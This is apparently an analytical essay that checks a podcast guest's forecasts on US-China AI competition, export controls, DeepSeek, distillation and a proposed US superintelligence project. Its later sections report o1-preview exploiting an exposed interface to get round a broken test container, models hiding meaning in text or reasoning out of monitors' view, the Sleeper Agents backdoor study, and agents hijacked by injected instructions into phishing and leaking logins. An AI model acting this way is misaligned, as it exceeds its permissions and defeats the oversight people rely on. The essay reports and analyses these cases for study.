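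Beijing was now limiting imports too. It let in the first H200s in August 2026, case by case, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. James also reports that Chinese chips had by then taken over the home market, much as Huang and Thompson had warned. Market share is an imperfect guide to whether the controls worked, though, because Chinese makers would gain share whenever foreign chips disappeared, even if China ended up with far less computing power. Because both governments were keeping chips out, China's shortage in 2026 can't be attributed to American rules alone.

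Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how they used Nvidia processors in data centres abroad. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports on the rule of 16 November 2026 that aims to stop this. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson mentions reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed arranged deals with Nvidia worth 12 billion dollars, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. That is more than the 10 billion dollars that Amodei thought hard to hide. Officials noticed the company, but nobody has publicly established how many chips reached China.

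### Harris's forecasts

Harris said that within 6 to 12 months the race would again depend on who had the most computing power, and that DeepSeek would struggle unless the state backed it "in a very big way". By the end of that period, in late January 2026, DeepSeek had taken no outside money. In late May it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 7.4 billion dollars. A national AI investment fund took part, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in the largest share, 20 billion yuan. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which is taken from an unconfirmed recording, he tells investors that "the government won't give me a single cent".

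DeepSeek struggled to get chips, but it was hardly struggling as a business. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* puts its valuation at about 52 billion dollars. According to the minutes Zhang describes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in July 2026, and most had arrived in the previous two months. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 50,000, unless that figure was too high or most of those chips served High-Flyer. Liang reportedly said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even with all its new money. If the minutes are genuine, Harris was largely right about DeepSeek.

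He also expected Western models to pull clearly ahead. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, compared with the 7 to 10 months that Amodei estimated for V3. The gap seems to have grown, as Harris predicted. But both estimates come from executives with something to gain, and neither covers China as a whole.

Liang reportedly blamed computing power for all the differences. But in the transcript, he says that DeepSeek lagged in high-quality training data, and that neither money nor chips determined how fast it could catch up. The chip restrictions probably explain much of the difference, but Liang had reason to stress them because he was asking for money to buy hardware.

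Harris's third forecast was that the gap between open and closed models would probably keep closing. This was in tension with his second, that China would fall behind, because DeepSeek's models are open. DeepSeek's own estimate suggests a wider gap, though other open models may be closer to the frontier. Open models have certainly become more useful. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

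### Copying as a substitute for chips

On these figures, DeepSeek is closer to the frontier than you would expect from its hardware. According to the minutes, it has about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. If costs fall fourfold a year, a company with that much computing power that was only as efficient as the leaders would be about 26 months behind, rather than 12 to 18.

The difference may be due to efficient engineering or to distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Distillation saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done the computation needed to find good answers. Thompson wrote in January 2025 that it would be odd if DeepSeek had not done this with American models, though he had no proof. Amodei took no position.

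Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated Chinese distillation of American models, partly to make up for a lack of chips, and says the practice could undercut the controls.

Distillation makes the controls look both more and less effective. Companies have more reason to train on another model's answers when they lack the chips to find those answers independently, but each success makes up for some of what the controls took away. Distillation also requires access to a better model, and it doesn't provide the chips needed to serve users. Thompson thought American companies could stop distillation only by cutting off access to their models, which chip controls don't do.

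## Harris's case: competition with China and unsolved alignment

Harris wanted the United States to stay ahead of China partly to have time to make advanced AI safe. He explained this on 31 January in reply to a Last Week in AI listener who asked whether too much caution in American regulation would now affect the race. Kurenkov saw a tension in this position. He called Harris "a big safety hawk" and asked what DeepSeek's success meant for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

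Harris's answer, combined with something he had said earlier in the episode about Stargate, comes to this:

1. China is a serious competitor in AI.
2. China can't be trusted to keep an agreement.
3. Nobody knows how to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task), and building it before anyone does would probably end badly.
4. The United States therefore needs a lead long enough for its companies to work on alignment without being rushed.

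Harris thought many people accepted only half of this argument. Some took the race seriously but avoided thinking about alignment, because solving it seemed to require a deal with Beijing. Others worried about alignment and counted on the US and Chinese governments to negotiate in good faith.

Harris never answered the listener's question about whether American regulation should be looser. Elsewhere in the episode he favoured deregulating power plants and data centres, because he thought America lagged China most in electricity. But he also liked the rule that made developers report their largest training runs. He seems to have wanted the government to restrict construction less while still monitoring the models.

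After R1, few people doubted that China was a serious competitor, even if it was short of chips. The rest of Harris's argument is more contested.

### Gladstone's plan for a national project

Harris told listeners that Gladstone had spent a year asking what follows if both worries are justified, and that it would publish the results in about two weeks. They came out in April. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, draw on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how the government could back an effort to build superintelligence. (The other author is Edouard Harris.)

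They argue that the United States has no real lead until it secures its AI companies. China can spy on those companies, but American intelligence agencies are not allowed to, so an advance in California could reach the Chinese military before the American one. Guarding the models would not be enough, because if saboteurs destroyed a secure data centre during a race, its owner would have to fall behind or continue somewhere less secure. One special forces operator thought an attacker could destroy a key component of a data centre for under $20,000. The head of security at the $2 billion site expected repairs to take at least six months.

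Harris and Harris's plan is more cautious than its title suggests. They want the government to slow China's progress, and to secure the American companies before pushing towards superintelligence. They also want it to pay for research on controlling AI, because they think the market rewards such work too little. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve the most dangerous training runs, and the project would need a way to stop if control looked too difficult. Better intelligence on China might give America "the choice not to build superintelligence at all".

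Readers can't check much of the evidence. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and many passages are blacked out, including much of the discussion of slowing China down. The public cases of Chinese espionage cited, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets, show a real threat, but they don't establish that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab.

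### How hard is it to control advanced AI?

The report supports the claim that control is unsolved with an example from OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The testers asked the model to retrieve a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running programs, but a bug kept the container from starting. The model completed the task in a way nobody intended, by scanning the network, finding an interface the testers had left exposed, and using it to start a new container that printed the text.

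Harris and Harris also report that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10% to 80%. They base this on conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading labs. The estimates show that insiders are worried, but they vary too much and come from too few people to establish how likely the outcome is. Harris and Harris are "optimistic" that control can be solved well enough for a national project, which is hard to reconcile with the upper end of the range.

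The argument also assumes that someone will build superintelligence fairly soon. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) disputes this. AI companies constantly say that human-level AI is close, which helps them attract investment, and the institute thinks such talk makes the technology seem inevitable. Harris and Harris partly anticipate this objection, having found no difference between the views of researchers with and without a financial stake in the labs. But people who expect superintelligence are more likely to take jobs building it.

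### Did R1-Zero show that readable reasoning has a cost?

Harris thought R1-Zero offered new evidence that control would be hard, because it mixed languages in its chain of thought (its written reasoning). People can read a model's chain of thought for signs of dangerous plans. When OpenAI presented this as good news for safety, Harris had warned that it wouldn't last.

DeepSeek treated the language mixing as a flaw, but Harris called it a feature. One German or Chinese word can carry the meaning of many English ones, so he thought the model was using whatever language let it think most efficiently. Making its reasoning readable would then reduce performance, or in his words, "human intelligibility is a tax". He expected competition to push companies towards better reasoning even if people could no longer follow it.

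Kurenkov recalled a similar case from 2017, when Facebook's researchers trained two models to bargain with each other and the models drifted into gibberish. He said the researchers fixed this by adding a reward for normal English. He found the drift unsurprising, since nothing had required the models to keep their messages readable.

That simpler explanation also fits R1-Zero. V3 had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese, and nothing in R1-Zero's training discouraged switching between them. DeepSeek also didn't reward short reasoning. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, which would be surprising if training mainly favored using fewer words.

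Harris correctly said that DeepSeek measured a slight drop in performance, but he wrongly attributed it to training R1 on readable worked examples. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a separate reward for language consistency, which they calculated as the share of words in the intended language. They tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than R1. The reward kept the model to one language, left its mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

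The final R1 also beat R1-Zero on many tests, narrowly in competition mathematics and by a wide margin on general requests. This shows that in early 2025 a company could have a readable model without giving up much performance. Making R1 readable may still have hurt its performance, but R1 had also received a lot of extra training that could have made up for the loss.

Harris predicted what would happen under more pressure, so R1 can't refute his prediction. The April report gives two further reasons to expect trouble. Models may learn to hide meaning in ordinary-looking text, and future ones may reason in internal numbers without writing anything down. Later research has tended to support his worry, as newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

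### Would America use its lead for safety?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from beliefs close to Harris's but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other countries will treat an American project to build it as a threat. Racing, they argue, would then make war more likely and leave less time for safety. They mainly dispute Harris's conclusion that America needs a lead, since someone could accept all his premises and still think racing for one would backfire.

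Suppose America is 12 months ahead of China and pauses its progress to work on control. If China keeps to its old pace, it catches up in 12 months. If the race has made China work 1.5 times as fast, it catches up in 8 months. If China has stolen the American model, the pause gains no time.

Harris and Harris accept part of this. They say America can't count on gaining enough time just by speeding up its own work, so they also want to slow China down. But China can slow America down too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rival powers will sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country dominance. The Gladstone report also predicts sabotage and admits that the race "could escalate without limit". But it argues that private companies would provoke the same response if they got close to superintelligence, so leaving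 the work to them would be no safer.

That is a fair reply to someone who wants to leave things as they are, but it doesn't answer someone who wants both countries to hold back. The report itself includes an argument for holding back, credited to Hendrycks. If each country were only trying to stop the other from building superintelligence, an attack on a data centre would do much less harm, because the owner could lock the model away safely instead of rushing to resume work in a less secure building.

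A lead also helps only if the people who have it are willing to slow down. Many of the lab insiders Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their bosses would act on signs that a model was deceiving them, especially under pressure to release it. The report therefore calls for outside checks on the decision to proceed.

The US government has embraced the race with China more readily than safety checks. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the aim as winning "a race to achieve global dominance". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Harris wanted the US to be ahead so that there would be time for safety, but for Trump, keeping the lead was a reason to do less about safety,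 which is what critics of racing feared.

### Can the two countries make agreements?

Harris said on air that China had "basically violated every" international security treaty it had joined. The April report offers much less support for this claim. Its two examples of why America can't trust its rivals are Russia's violation of a medium-range missile treaty that China never joined, and China's growing nuclear arsenal, which no treaty caps. China has reportedly refused to discuss the build-up, which is a reason to expect difficult talks but doesn't show that it violated a treaty.

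China's record on international agreements is mixed. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), the political scientist Evan Medeiros traces how China came to accept many of the rules against spreading nuclear weapons and missiles, often under American pressure, though its compliance was uneven. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery. The case suggests that detection can matter more than trust, although the stakes were far lower than with superintelligence.

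Harris and Harris come close to saying this. They report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, but they would themselves consider an agreement that America could verify. For instance, chips might carry tamper-proof monitors that show how their owners use them. They thought this technology was years away and wanted the project to help develop it. They therefore rule out only agreements based on trust, though on the podcast Harris had seemed to rule out all agreements.

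Some useful agreements need neither trust nor special chips. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who think talks would teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. Neither argument requires China to be trustworthy, so both challenge the idea that distrust makes cooperation pointless.

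The two governments had already held one round of AI talks, in May 2024, but a two-year gap followed, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to resume them in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

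China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

It is unclear how the channel will work. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,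 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

None of these commitments publicly limits what either country may build, so they don't show that China would keep an agreement with such limits. But Harris was too pessimistic if he meant that the two countries couldn't cooperate on AI safety at all. An incident channel can work between rivals, because both benefit if a warning prevents an accident or a misunderstanding.

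Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, a lead can bring cooperation as well as time. But he was one of the negotiators, and China had its own reasons to worry about dangerous models.

### Two warnings about Chinese models

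Harris also saw more immediate risks in using Chinese AI. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of the Google Play store, and it sent users' data to servers in China. Harris said the Chinese military has whatever a Chinese company has, referring to "civil-military fusion", China's policy of making civilian technology serve its armed forces. He added that this wouldn't matter to everyone. Kurenkov thought the app was a good free product for people who kept sensitive information out of it.

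Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so the government could demand DeepSeek's user data. That doesn't mean the military automatically receives all of it. An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. A user with secrets to protect has good reason to avoid the app even without proof.

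Such a user can still use R1 because DeepSeek published the weights. The search company Perplexity quickly began running the model on servers in the United States, so its customers' questions no longer had to go to DeepSeek. This largely removes the first risk.

Moving a model to an American server doesn't remove the second risk, which is that a developer could train it to behave badly in certain circumstances, because the hidden behaviour would move with the model. Harris raised this risk while discussing an Alibaba model that could operate a computer. An agent like that might send emails or copy private files, and he imagined people discovering a year later that attackers could exploit Chinese agents already in wide use. He said he suspected nobody was doing this yet.

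Open weights let outsiders test a model as much as they like, and even retrain it. Kurenkov pointed out that people could easily get round the political censorship in the open version. Censorship is easy to find, though, because testers know which questions to ask. A hidden behaviour might appear only after a phrase nobody thinks to try, and researchers can't read billions of weights as they would read a program's code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

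The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found a different weakness in its September 2025 review of DeepSeek's models. Agents built on an updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

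The center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It supports Harris's concern about giving these agents access to a computer, though not his suggestion that a developer might plant something in them. DeepSeek may simply have done less to protect its models, and any criminal could exploit that. Companies can reduce both dangers by limiting which files an agent can open and which websites it can contact.

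Harris and Harris quote a former Israeli intelligence operative who feared that China or Russia might plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) in an American superintelligence. They also say that the United States might need to plant backdoors in its rivals' models, including China's, but warn that this could cause those models to escape control.
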